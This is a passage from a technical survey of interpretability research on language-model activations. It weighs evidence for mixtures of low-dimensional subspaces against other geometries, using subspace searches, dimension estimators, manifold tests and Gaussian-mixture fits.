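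$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert (Rh_n)^{(s)} - (Rh_{n^*})^{(s)}\big\rVert$$

Small distances within blocks also mean, roughly, that the blocks share little information. For GPT-2 small, the method starts with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions each and merges pairs that still share too much information after training.

The blocks always fill the whole space, so every vector has an exact decomposition. A successful search is therefore not evidence against a mixture. If the data followed Definition 1 with twelve groups of equal size, eleven out of twelve tokens would have only weak noise in any given subspace. Those tokens would lie close together there, so the method would probably find the mixture's subspaces too. The relevant evidence is the information that a single token carries in each block.

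To examine this, Huang and Hahn collected about 1.2 million activations. They projected a token's activation onto one subspace and searched for other activations that pointed in nearly the same direction there, usually with a cosine above 0.85. Anything these neighbours have in common is information that the subspace could carry. In layer 4, counting from zero, the search produced 11 subspaces:

| Main content | Subspaces | Total dimensions |
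|---|---|---|
| The most recent tokens, including one subspace that mostly holds the exact current token | 5 | 512 |
| Whether the current token is a repetition | 1 | 64 |
| Previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic or main subject | 1 | 32 |
| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

For example, the vector for the token "a" in the phrase "under a different licence" had different neighbours when projected onto each of four subspaces. In the first, its neighbours were other occurrences of "a". In the second, they were tokens that followed "under". In the third, they were tokens at about the same position, around 118, and in the fourth, they were tokens in passages about licences and permission.

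The division is imperfect, because the repetition subspace responds to repetition mainly when the current token is relatively uncommon and otherwise represents the token itself. Huang and Hahn suggest that the absence of a repeat may leave the subspace in a default state, or that the method may have merged two subspaces.

### The GPT-2 test suite

Neighbours show what information a subspace contains, but not whether the model uses it. Huang and Hahn tested whether the model uses this information on two tasks for which earlier researchers had traced GPT-2's computations. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other, it completes the last year in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that it is later than 1732.

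They ran the model on a sentence and on an altered version, then copied the activation in one subspace from the altered run into the original. If a single subspace holds the altered information, copying that subspace should change the answer, while copying any other should have little effect. They measured how unequal the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces matter equally and close to 1 if only one matters. Based on examples, they judged scores above 0.6 satisfactory.

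| Altered information | Layer | Huang and Hahn's subspaces | Clusters of SAE features | Best of four simpler divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Position of the subject | 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Position of the subject | 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Name of the subject | 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Starting year | 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The simpler divisions used the original coordinates, a random rotation and two orderings of the principal components. Huang and Hahn also calculated versions of the score that adjust for each subspace's dimension and variance. Averaged over all versions and tests, their method scored 0.71, the SAE clusters 0.56 and the best simpler division 0.38. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated because it came from the best of 24 settings on the same tests, but even the worst setting scored 0.52.

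The previous-token result is the clearest. Copying the subspace that the neighbour search had linked to the previous token changed the difference between the two names' logits by 3.60, while copying any other subspace changed it by at most 0.03. By contrast, the subject's name in layer 8 seems to be spread over several subspaces.

The starting-year test also shows that variance is a poor guide to how much a subspace affects the model's answer. Copying one subspace, which held about 4% of the variance in layer 9, lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points. Two others together held about 40% of the variance, but copying them lowered the probability by only 1.2 and 0.7 points. Low variance alone is therefore not a good reason to treat a component as noise.

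Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces in larger models as well. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a sentence prompting it to name the prize's field. Altering one 256-dimensional subspace disrupted answers from the model's own knowledge, and altering a different 64-dimensional subspace disrupted answers copied from the prompt. Because they altered the subspaces at every token in the prompt, the result doesn't show that any single token used both.

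### Meaning and spelling in Llama-2-7b

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, started from attention heads instead. Earlier work had identified concept heads, which copy the meanings of words from the preceding text, and token heads, which copy the exact tokens. Feucht and colleagues took the top 80 heads of each kind in Llama-2-7b and summed the matrices that determine what each head reads and writes. Multiplying an activation by either sum extracts the information that the corresponding heads would copy.

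The result was tested with word arithmetic. If relations between words are consistent directions, the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should be closest to "Beijing". The concept heads' matrix raised accuracy on such problems from 47% to 80%. The token heads' matrix worked better for changes in spelling, where "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" should give "dancing".

The combined heads cover all 4,096 dimensions, so neither matrix projects onto a small subspace. Feucht and colleagues therefore kept only the strongest directions of each matrix. Accuracy held at ranks as low as 256, so the relevant information fits in about 6% of the dimensions.

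The improvement from 47% to 80% is also compatible with a mixture, since projecting a token onto its own subspace removes noise. But the two matrices work best for different kinds of information, and both could turn singular nouns into plurals, which suggests that a noun's vector carries its meaning and its spelling at the same time. The evidence that meaning and spelling occupy separate subspaces is weaker, because similar success on plurals could also come from directions the two matrices share.

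### Does each token belong to one subspace?

Wang and colleagues allow a token to have components outside its own subspace, but only as random noise. The neighbour searches in GPT-2 contradict this. If two tokens have independent noise of equal strength in all directions of a 64-dimensional subspace, the chance that their cosine in that subspace exceeds 0.85 is about 2 in 10^19. A search through 1.2 million activations would find no neighbours that close, let alone ones that follow the same word. At most one of the four subspaces in the "a" example could be the token's own, so under their model the other three should have looked like noise.

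This token therefore does not belong to just one subspace, although the subspaces appear to be real and the model uses at least some of them. The same applies to Shai and colleagues' network, where each activation has a component for each of the five processes.

A defender of the mixture could reply that membership holds within each subspace or attention head. Huang and Hahn's account of mutually exclusive features similarly implies that each activation in the previous-token subspace should lie near one of many lines, one for each possible previous token. They expect an SAE with a single active direction, trained inside such a subspace, to find these alternatives, but they offer this as a conceptual comparison, not an experimental result.

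*Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) provides some evidence of groups inside a small subspace. The experiments gave six language models prompts with five worked examples, such as countries and their capitals. In a three-dimensional subspace chosen for each task, the question words, separators and answer words formed distinct clusters. Editing the final token's representation within this subspace changed at least 96% of answers in three models, although in Gemma 3 27B it changed 9% to 72%, depending on the task. The clusters reflect roles in a fixed prompt format, so they may not appear in ordinary text.

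Some of Huang and Hahn's examples suggest that a token can belong to more than one group even within a single subspace. For a token that followed "copyrighted work", some neighbours in the previous-token subspace followed "work" and others followed forms of "copyright". Huang and Hahn conclude that the subspace held both words at once. The position subspace is also hard to divide into separate groups, because nearby positions have similar vectors.

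Even if the reply is right, it describes a different model, in which each token belongs to one group in every subspace instead of one group overall. Theorem 1 would no longer explain how attention removes noise, because its gain depends on all heads but one giving the token negligible weight. If a token had a strong signal in all heads, each head would give it a large weight and amplify its component in that head's subspace by the same factor, so the token's vector would become longer without moving closer to any one subspace.

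## Measurements of dimension

Experiments on known processes and GPT-2's subspaces examine what single tokens contain. Claims that token representations are low-dimensional more often rest on a measured dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies. Researchers measure this in at least four ways, and the results can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same vectors.

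### Four instruments

The simplest method is to run PCA and count the components needed to capture a chosen share of the variance. The count depends heavily on that share. In the GPT-2-sized example of Definition 1 with $\delta = 0.2$, the 64 signal directions hold 69% of a group's variance, so a 69% threshold gives a dimension of 64. A 95% threshold gives 653, because weak noise in the other 704 directions makes up the remaining 31% of the variance.

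Stable rank, which Fel and colleagues used to measure their blocks, needs no threshold. For a matrix $A$ with one row per token and singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, it is

$$\text{srank}(A) = \frac{\lVert A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Each $\sigma_i^2$ is the tokens' total energy in one direction. If one direction has energy 100 and fifty others have energy 1 each, the stable rank is 150/100 = 1.5. PCA with a 95% threshold would count 44 directions in the same data.

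A rank-limited probe measures how many directions a classifier needs to predict a property such as part of speech. The researcher projects the vectors onto $d$ dimensions, trains a classifier on the result and looks for the smallest $d$ that gives nearly the best accuracy. This number can be small even when the vectors fill the whole space. If the sign of the first coordinate determined the label of every point in a round 768-dimensional cloud, the probe would need only one direction.

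Nearest-neighbour methods estimate dimension from distances. The best-known one, TwoNN, uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as $r^d$. If the density is roughly constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second, so the chance that $r_1$ is less than a fraction $x$ of $r_2$ is $x^d$. The logarithm of the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ then has an average of $1/d$, which gives the estimate

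$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^N \log \mu_i}$$

For four points with ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, the logarithms add up to 1.376, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.376, or about 2.9. If all four ratios were 1.01, the estimate would be about 100. The Levina–Bickel estimator extends the idea to the nearest $k$ neighbours. With enough points, these methods assign a circle one dimension, while PCA needs two because the circle is curved.

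### Languages as subspaces

*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) fitted an affine subspace to each of 88 languages in XLM-R, a 12-layer model of width 768 that predicts missing words. For each language and layer, it centred 262,000 token representations on their mean and kept enough principal directions to account for a fixed share of the variance. The median subspace had 335 dimensions, less than half the model's width but much more than the 64 in the GPT-2-sized example.

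Chang and colleagues then projected each language's representations onto its own subspace and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts worse. Perplexity generally rose only a little, but projecting onto another language's subspace raised it substantially, as one would expect if each language had its own subspace. In the deeper layers, most of this increase came from the difference between the languages' means. When they shifted the other subspace to pass through the first language's mean, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace. In layers 6 to 11, apart from their means, two languages differed on average by the equivalent of a rotation of less than five degrees or a stretch of each axis by a factor of less than 1.6.

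XLM-R's languages therefore look like roughly parallel copies of one subspace with different centres. In Definition 1, by contrast, the subspaces are perpendicular and share a centre at the origin. The centres also affect the model's output. When Chang and colleagues shifted representations by the difference between two language means and projected them onto the target language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens in the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%.

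More recent models don't confine language to a few directions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and measured how much of the difference between two translations lies in a ten-dimensional language subspace. The share was lowest between 51% and 67% of the way through each model, where two methods of finding the subspace captured 24% to 46% of the difference on a set of school-level problems. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, tested on harder problems, enlarging the subspace from 10 to 100 dimensions increased the share from 48% to 74%.

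Punglia and colleagues also removed the subspace and trained a new linear classifier on what was left, and it still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy. As a control, they used PCA directions found without language labels. In two of the four models, these directions captured more at the low points than one of the two language methods did. Much of the "language subspace" may therefore consist of directions in which the activations vary a lot anyway.

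### Grammar, topics and clusters

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, used rank-limited probes on BERT and on ELMo, an older recurrent model. The probes predicted one of 45 parts of speech for a word, or one of 45 grammatical relations between two words. As a control, they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones that the probe had to memorise. The table shows the probe's accuracy in BERT and the smallest number of dimensions at which accuracy was within five percentage points of the best result.

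| BERT layer | Part of speech | Grammatical relation | Arbitrary labels for parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84%, 5 dimensions | 88%, 6 dimensions | 80%, 128 dimensions |
| 4 | 88%, 6 dimensions | 90%, 5 dimensions | 80%, 128 dimensions |
| 8 | 88%, 7 dimensions | 90%, 5 dimensions | 75%, 256 dimensions |
| 12 | 85%, 10 dimensions | 88%, 6 dimensions | 68%, 256 dimensions |

In the control, arbitrary labels needed far more dimensions, so the small numbers are specific to grammar. The control worked less well for a third task, finding the word that another word depends on. In the same layers, that task took 13 to 20 dimensions, but its arbitrary version took only 9 to 12.

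A probe finds a subspace that is sufficient for reading a property, but the same information may also exist elsewhere, as the language experiments show. The subspace may also hold little of the variance. For example, *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports that linear maps predicting listeners' brain activity from a model's activations typically worked best at ranks far below the full width. The directions these maps used formed a much smaller subspace than the main axes of variance would suggest.

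In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models on texts from six scientific topics. They report that high-level semantic information consistently lies in low-dimensional subspaces and that the topics are linearly separable, meaning flat boundaries can divide them. The separation was clearer in deeper layers and with prompts that called for structured reasoning.

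If the topics are the groups in Definition 1, their linear separability does not fit the definition. Every group is centred on the origin, so at least half of each group lies on the same side of any flat boundary. In the GPT-2-sized example, the best flat boundary between two groups would classify only 66% of tokens correctly. Groups with different centres can be easy to separate, even if they lie in the same subspace.

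Earlier work also reported clusters with separate centres. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) found isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds in the contextual vectors of models such as BERT. The vectors as a whole crowd into a narrow cone, but the paper argues that the space still contains isotropy, meaning an even spread over all directions. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) tested this by sorting the vectors into clusters and centring each cluster on its own mean. BERT and its later variant RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 did not, contrary to the first paper, possibly because that paper measured isotropy by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity can't show whether a cluster is low-rank, because the average cosine between tokens in one group of Definition 1 is zero, just as it is in a round cloud that fills all 768 dimensions.

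### Dimension around a single token or text

*Less is More* applies TwoNN locally, estimating the dimension around each token from its 128 nearest neighbours in a sample of 60,000 tokens. In the last layer of RoBERTa-base, the estimates varied widely from token to token. Subspaces of different dimensions would produce such a spread, but so would estimation errors on a curved surface with uneven density.

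Estimates of local dimension also depend on the text. Training RoBERTa further on dialogues from one dataset lowered the mean local dimension for other dialogues in that dataset by 1.19 standard deviations. For Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles, the change was about 0.1 standard deviations or less. An estimate from one dataset may therefore not hold for another, even for the same model.

In *Less is More*, each point is a token. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) instead represented each excerpt of up to 100 tokens by the hidden state of its last token. It used one early, one middle and one late layer of Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B, and estimated the dimension around each excerpt from its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other excerpts. The mean dimension rose from the early to the middle layer in all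 three models, then fell or levelled off.

They also tried to predict each excerpt's dimension from 46 features, such as sentence length, the mix of parts of speech and the shape of the parse tree. The features explained 44% to 55% of the variation in the middle layers, compared with 25% to 27% in the early layers and 26% to 43% in the late ones. Word frequency contributed almost nothing. The local geometry thus depends on grammar, though this doesn't show whether excerpts with different grammar lie in separate subspaces.

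Domenichelli and colleagues chose 1,000 neighbours because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates, but they point out that a neighbourhood that gives stable estimates isn't necessarily local. This matters for a mixture, where a large neighbourhood can include tokens from several groups. In the GPT-2-sized example, the expected squared distance between two tokens is about 184 whether or not they belong to the same group. With 15,000 tokens in twelve equal groups, roughly four in five of a token's 1,000 nearest neighbours would come from other groups. An estimate from that neighbourhood would describe a blend of subspaces and could miss the low dimension of each one.

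### Stable rank of attention activations

*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam et al., 2026) measured the stable rank of queries, keys and values in every layer of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The stable rank was about 0.1% of the maximum for queries and keys, and about 0.5% for values. If the maximum is the model's width of 8,192, these are about 8 and 41 dimensions.

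A query, key or value matrix that picks out a few directions gives low-rank output even when the residual stream fills the whole space. The stable rank formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so a large component that all tokens share can make the stable rank very small. For example, shifting a round cloud of tokens with variance 1 in each of 128 dimensions by a vector with a squared length of 128 lowers the stable rank from 128 to 256/129, or about 2, although the tokens still vary equally in all directions.

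The training results are more direct evidence that keys and values can be low-dimensional. Ramasinghe and colleagues restricted keys and values to low-dimensional subspaces so that they could train models on long texts split across many computers with slow connections. This compressed the data sent between computers by more than 95% without hurting convergence. They suspected that one subspace would be too restrictive for varied text, so they let the model rotate it slightly for each chunk of a text. They call the result a mixture of subspaces, but each subspace belongs to a chunk of text instead of a single token, and all are small rotations of the same one.

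### The embedding table

The embedding table needs separate treatment because its vectors don't depend on context. Much of the debate about its dimension concerns the manifold hypothesis. A manifold is a shape, such as the surface of a ball, that looks flat around every point if one zooms in far enough. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere.

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether the embeddings around each token form a manifold. It counts the other tokens within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the count grows as $r^d$ for small $r$, so a plot of its logarithm against $\log r$ is a straight line with slope $d$. If the slope changes significantly, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

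They also tested a looser "fibre bundle" hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows. This happens with a long, narrow strip, which looks two-dimensional within a small ball and one-dimensional within a large one. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the slope rises.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Share of tokens | Fibre bundle rejected | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
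|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The rejections affect only about one token in a thousand, although Robinson and colleagues describe them as frequent. This rate is close to the test's significance level of 0.001, which would produce about 50 false rejections among 50,257 tokens without a correction for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even without a correction, chance would poorly explain the most extreme results. The smallest p-value for GPT-2 is about 3 × 10^-8, while the smallest of 50,257 p-values produced by chance would typically be around 2 × 10^-5.

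In principle, one genuine exception would refute the hypothesis for the whole table. But the test is valid only up to a distance that depends on how sharply the surface bends, and Robinson and colleagues estimated this distance by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A rejection at a token can therefore mean either that the table isn't a manifold there or that it is a strongly curved manifold. Robinson and colleagues also base their conclusion on the large differences in estimated dimension between tokens.

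*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) gives another explanation for many of those differences. Embedding tables often contain a group of very short vectors near the origin. Suppose the other vectors have length 1 and point in many different directions. In a high-dimensional space, they are nearly perpendicular to each other, so two of them are about 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 from the short vectors. A typical token's two nearest neighbours are then both short vectors, at nearly the same distance. If these distances are 1.000 and 1.002, TwoNN gives a dimension of about 500 at that token, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged.

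To test this, Quemy removed the shortest 10% of vectors from the tables of eleven models. In a second test, he kept all the vectors but scaled them to the same length. The table gives some of the Levina–Bickel estimates, based on five neighbours.

| Model | Full table | Shortest 10% removed | All vectors scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Pythia-160M | 27 | 10 | 11 |
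| Pythia-2.8B | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-4 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| K3 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 71 | 18 | 90 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 754 | 74 | 34 |

Removing 10% of the vectors at random raised the estimates slightly. GLM-4.7 is an exception to the scaling result because it has 485 near-zero vectors that all point the same way, so scaling puts them at a single point and creates a new cluster of close neighbours. Earlier estimates of the dimension of Pythia's table grew with model size, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion, but without the short vectors the estimates lie between about 10 and 17 at every size.

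Quemy then reran Robinson and colleagues' test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. At the smaller radius, removing the short vectors lowered the median estimated dimension from 507 to 41 and the share of tokens with estimates above 300 from 82% to zero. The number of tokens at which the test rejected the manifold hypothesis fell only from three to two. The short vectors therefore account for most of the very high estimates, but not for the few rejections.

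PCA gives different results on the same kind of table. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of each token and counted the components needed for 95% of their variance. In GPT-2 medium, whose width is 1,024, their examples range from 508 for the token "56" to 635 for "oit". A round Gaussian cloud scored 611 by the same method, so values of this size can arise without the lower-dimensional manifold that they take them to indicate. The differences between tokens, which Lee and colleagues themselves stress, are more informative. Tokens with lower values, such as numbers and "police", tend to have neighbours with related meanings.

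### Why a union of subspaces is not a manifold

A union of subspaces is usually not a manifold, so rejecting the manifold hypothesis does not count against it. For example, removing the point where two lines cross leaves four pieces. Removing a point from a single line leaves only two, so the crossing does not look like a single line at any scale. All subspaces contain the origin, so any union of them has at least one such crossing unless one member contains all the others.

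A union can also fail the slope test away from the crossing. Suppose a plane and a line perpendicular to it have one data point per unit of area or length. A ball of radius $r$, centred on the line at distance 1 from the plane, contains about $2r$ points from the line. Once $r$ exceeds 1, the ball also contains a disc of the plane with area $\pi(r^2 - 1)$. The total count is about 2 at radius 1 and 13.4 at radius 2. On the logarithmic plot, the slope is 1 up to radius 1 and averages 2.7 between radius 1 and radius 2. Because the slope rises, this union violates the fibre-bundle hypothesis too.

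*The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) describes the embedding tables of GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral as stratified manifolds, which are made of manifold pieces that may have different dimensions. A union of subspaces is one example, but the pieces can also be curved. The 2025 test cannot distinguish flat pieces from curved ones, since it rejects a smooth shape without identifying the alternative. Some of the tokens it flagged, such as "affect" and "monitor", can be either a noun or a verb, so words with several uses may lie where pieces meet.

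In the GPT-2-sized example, noise spreads the tokens through all 768 dimensions, and a cloud that fills the space is a manifold. The separate subspaces are visible only at distances large enough for the signal to outweigh the noise.

### What a low dimension leaves open

A single estimate of dimension can't show whether tokens lie in one shared subspace or many, or on a flat or curved surface. Distinguishing these cases also requires repeating the fit at increasing radii and comparing it with a fit of one global subspace of the same size.

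Growing the neighbourhood's radius helps to detect curvature, which matters for features such as the circles that represent weekdays and months. A short piece of a circle looks almost flat, since a straight line captures about 98% of the variance of a 57-degree arc. On the full circle, a straight line captures only 50%. On a flat piece, the fit would stay equally good until the neighbourhood reached another piece.

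| Structure | Local fit as the radius grows | One global subspace of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| One flat subspace | Stays good | Fits equally well |
| Several flat subspaces | Stays good, then worsens when other groups enter | Fits much worse |
| One curved surface | Worsens gradually | Fits worse if the surface bends strongly |

The last column requires a local and a global subspace with the same number of dimensions. In the GPT-2-sized example, a group's own 64-dimensional subspace captures 69% of its variance, but no single 64-dimensional subspace captures more than 8% of the variance of all twelve groups together. Such a gap would be evidence for several subspaces or a curved surface, and the growing radius could then help distinguish the two. Centring each group first is also important, because groups that differ only in their means can otherwise look like separate subspaces.

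Chang and colleagues came close to this comparison when they swapped subspaces between languages. The swaps did little harm in XLM-R's middle layers once the means were correct, so the low dimension of each language's representations is weak evidence for 88 separate subspaces.

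## Fitting a Gaussian mixture to activations

The most direct test of a mixture model is to fit one to activations. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of up to 32,000 low-rank Gaussians to the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) and believe they are the first to apply it to language models.

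### The model

A factor analyzer describes a cloud of points by a few directions of variation plus separate noise in each coordinate. An MFA combines K of them. To generate an activation, the model picks component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then sets

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_R), \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi)$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the component's centre. The matrix $W_k$ has $R$ columns, called loadings, which span the component's own subspace, and $z$ holds the activation's coordinates along them. The noise covariance $\Psi$ is diagonal, so each coordinate has independent noise with its own variance, and all components share it. The covariance of a component and the density of the whole mixture are

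$$C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi, \qquad p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)$$

An MFA is more general than Definition 1, which centres every group on the origin and gives it equal variance in all its signal directions. In an MFA, the centres can lie anywhere and the loadings can have different lengths. The subspaces can also overlap or coincide, whereas Wang and colleagues assume for their analysis that they are perpendicular.

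When the subspaces in Definition 1 fill the space, the definition is a special case of the MFA in which all centres are at the origin and the noise is equal in every coordinate. An MFA fit could therefore have supported Definition 1 by producing centres close to the origin. In the experiments, however, the centres contributed much to the MFA's results.

### Training and decomposition

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs on layers 6 and 18 of Gemma and layers 8 and 22 of Llama. The MFAs had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, each with ten loadings. They fitted each MFA to 100 million activations on The Pile, a large collection of texts, which is about 3,100 activations per component for the largest MFAs.

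Training started from K-means, a clustering method that alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. The loadings started at random values. Gradient descent then adjusted the centres, loadings, noise and mixture weights together to increase the likelihood of the training data.

The components that a training run finds depend on where the centres start. Starting from randomly chosen activations made training converge slightly faster than starting from K-means, but to a lower likelihood. Fully random centres often led to poor solutions. The average distance between the learned centres was 108 after K-means, 144 after starting from random activations and 72 after a fully random start.

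A trained MFA assigns an activation by Bayes's rule. The responsibility of component $k$ is the probability that it produced $x$:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_j, C_j)}$$

The model then estimates the coordinates of $x$ within each component and adds up the components' reconstructions, weighted by responsibility:

$$\hat z_k = (I + W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} W_k)^{-1} W_k^\top \Psi^{-1} (x - \mu_k), \qquad \hat x = \sum_k R_k(x)\,(\mu_k + W_k \hat z_k)$$

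The formula for $\hat z_k$ shrinks the coordinates to allow for noise. Suppose a component has one loading of length 2 and noise variance 1. If an activation lies 5 units from the centre along the loading, the estimated signal is 4 units and the estimated noise is 1.

When one responsibility is close to 1, the reconstruction is one centre plus an offset in one ten-dimensional subspace. This makes the MFA a real mixture model, unlike the sparse decompositions.

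### Reconstruction error

Shafran and colleagues measured reconstruction error on 10 million held-out activations from Wikipedia. They compared the MFAs with published SAEs and with K-means, which replaces each activation with its nearest centre. The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate.

| Layer | SAE | MFA, 1K | K-means, 1K | MFA, 8K | K-means, 8K | MFA, 32K | K-means, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
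| Gemma 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 1.530 | 0.896 | 1.265 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 7.629 | 4.678 | 6.622 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

K-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of an MFA with the same number of components, so each component's ten local directions remove roughly a quarter to a third of the error that the centres leave. Ten random directions would remove less than half a percent in spaces of this size. An MFA with 1,000 components stores only 11,000 vectors (centres and loadings), yet it did at least as well at every layer as K-means with 32,000 centres.

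Some reduction in error would occur whatever the shape of the regions. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) proved in *SplInterp* that, once the space is divided into regions, the flat that best approximates each region passes through its mean along its leading principal components. The squared error falls by exactly the variance in those components. The proof doesn't assume Gaussian data, so the reduction shows that points within a region vary more in some directions than in others, but not that they follow a Gaussian distribution.

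It also doesn't show that the regions need *different* directions. If activations varied most along the same ten directions in every region, each component would learn a copy of them and the error would fall just as much. Another baseline, with K-means centres and ten directions shared by all regions, is needed to rule this out. There is some evidence that one shared subspace is not enough for good reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that SAEs with 64 active directions reconstructed activations better than a single 64-dimensional subspace from PCA. But an SAE can combine its directions freely, so this result favours neither a mixture nor a sparse sum.

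In Shafran and colleagues' figures, the MFA had lower error than the SAEs in four of the twelve comparisons: at all three sizes at Llama's layer 8, and with 32,000 components at Gemma's layer 18. They write, however, that SAEs had lower error in all settings.

The result at Llama's layer 8 is odd, because even K-means with 1,000 centres had less than a third of the SAE's error. Massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions and coordinates, could explain it. Delisle and Tan found that 97% of the variance in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B lay along one direction, but only 3% did when they left out the first token of each text. With a 97% share, an SAE that missed 2% of the variance along this direction would have an error of 1.94% of the total variance, which is more than it would have from missing half of the variance in all other directions. K-means can place a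 centre on the first tokens and, if they are nearly alike, reproduce them almost exactly. If the Wikipedia test included first tokens, the MFA's advantage at this layer may have little to do with ordinary words.

The comparison with SAEs is also uneven because the dictionaries differ in size. The SAEs for Gemma had about 65,000 directions, while an MFA with 8,000 components has 88,000 vectors and one with 32,000 has 352,000, more than five times as many as the SAE. The MFA's narrow win at Gemma's layer 18 came with a much larger dictionary. However, the MFA describes each activation more briefly, with a choice of component and ten coordinates, while an SAE typically uses dozens of active directions.

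The table doesn't show how well any method fits in absolute terms, because it doesn't include the total variance of the activations. An error of 0.8 per coordinate would be poor if the variance per coordinate were 1 and good if it were 20.

The effect of adding components is more informative. Per doubling, the error fell by 6.6% up to 8,000 components and 5.5% beyond that at Gemma's layer 6, and by 7.3% and then 6.1% at Llama's layer 22. Only Gemma's layer 18 slowed clearly, from 4.8% to 2.2%. Shafran and colleagues describe diminishing returns beyond 8,000 components, but their first increase was eightfold and their second only fourfold. The error was still falling at 32,000 components. If the activations came from a few thousand flat groups of at most ten dimensions each, it should have stopped falling once the MFA had enough components to cover them.

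### Regions and their neighbours

To find out what the components represent, Shafran and colleagues sampled 250 components from each MFA. They used GPT-5-mini to label each one narrow or broad, based on 25 typical contexts. A narrow component covers a specific pattern, such as the word "in" in various contexts, and a broad one covers a theme, such as films or emotions. Human annotators gave the same label as GPT-5-mini for all 29 components in a sample.

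Larger MFAs had more narrow components in Gemma, but in Llama most components stayed broad even with 32,000 of them. Components therefore don't correspond to the same kind of thing in the two models, and their content also changes with the number of components the researcher chooses.

Directions within a component, called loadings, often had a recognisable meaning. One narrow component in Llama centred on the token "National". Moving an activation towards its centre made words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. One loading favoured "League" and "Football", and another "Commission" and "Congress". GPT-5-mini labelled the loadings as semantic or syntactic, and by its labels narrow components varied more in syntax and broad ones more in semantics. These labels are less certain, because human annotators agreed only weakly with one another on them (a Cohen's kappa of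 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

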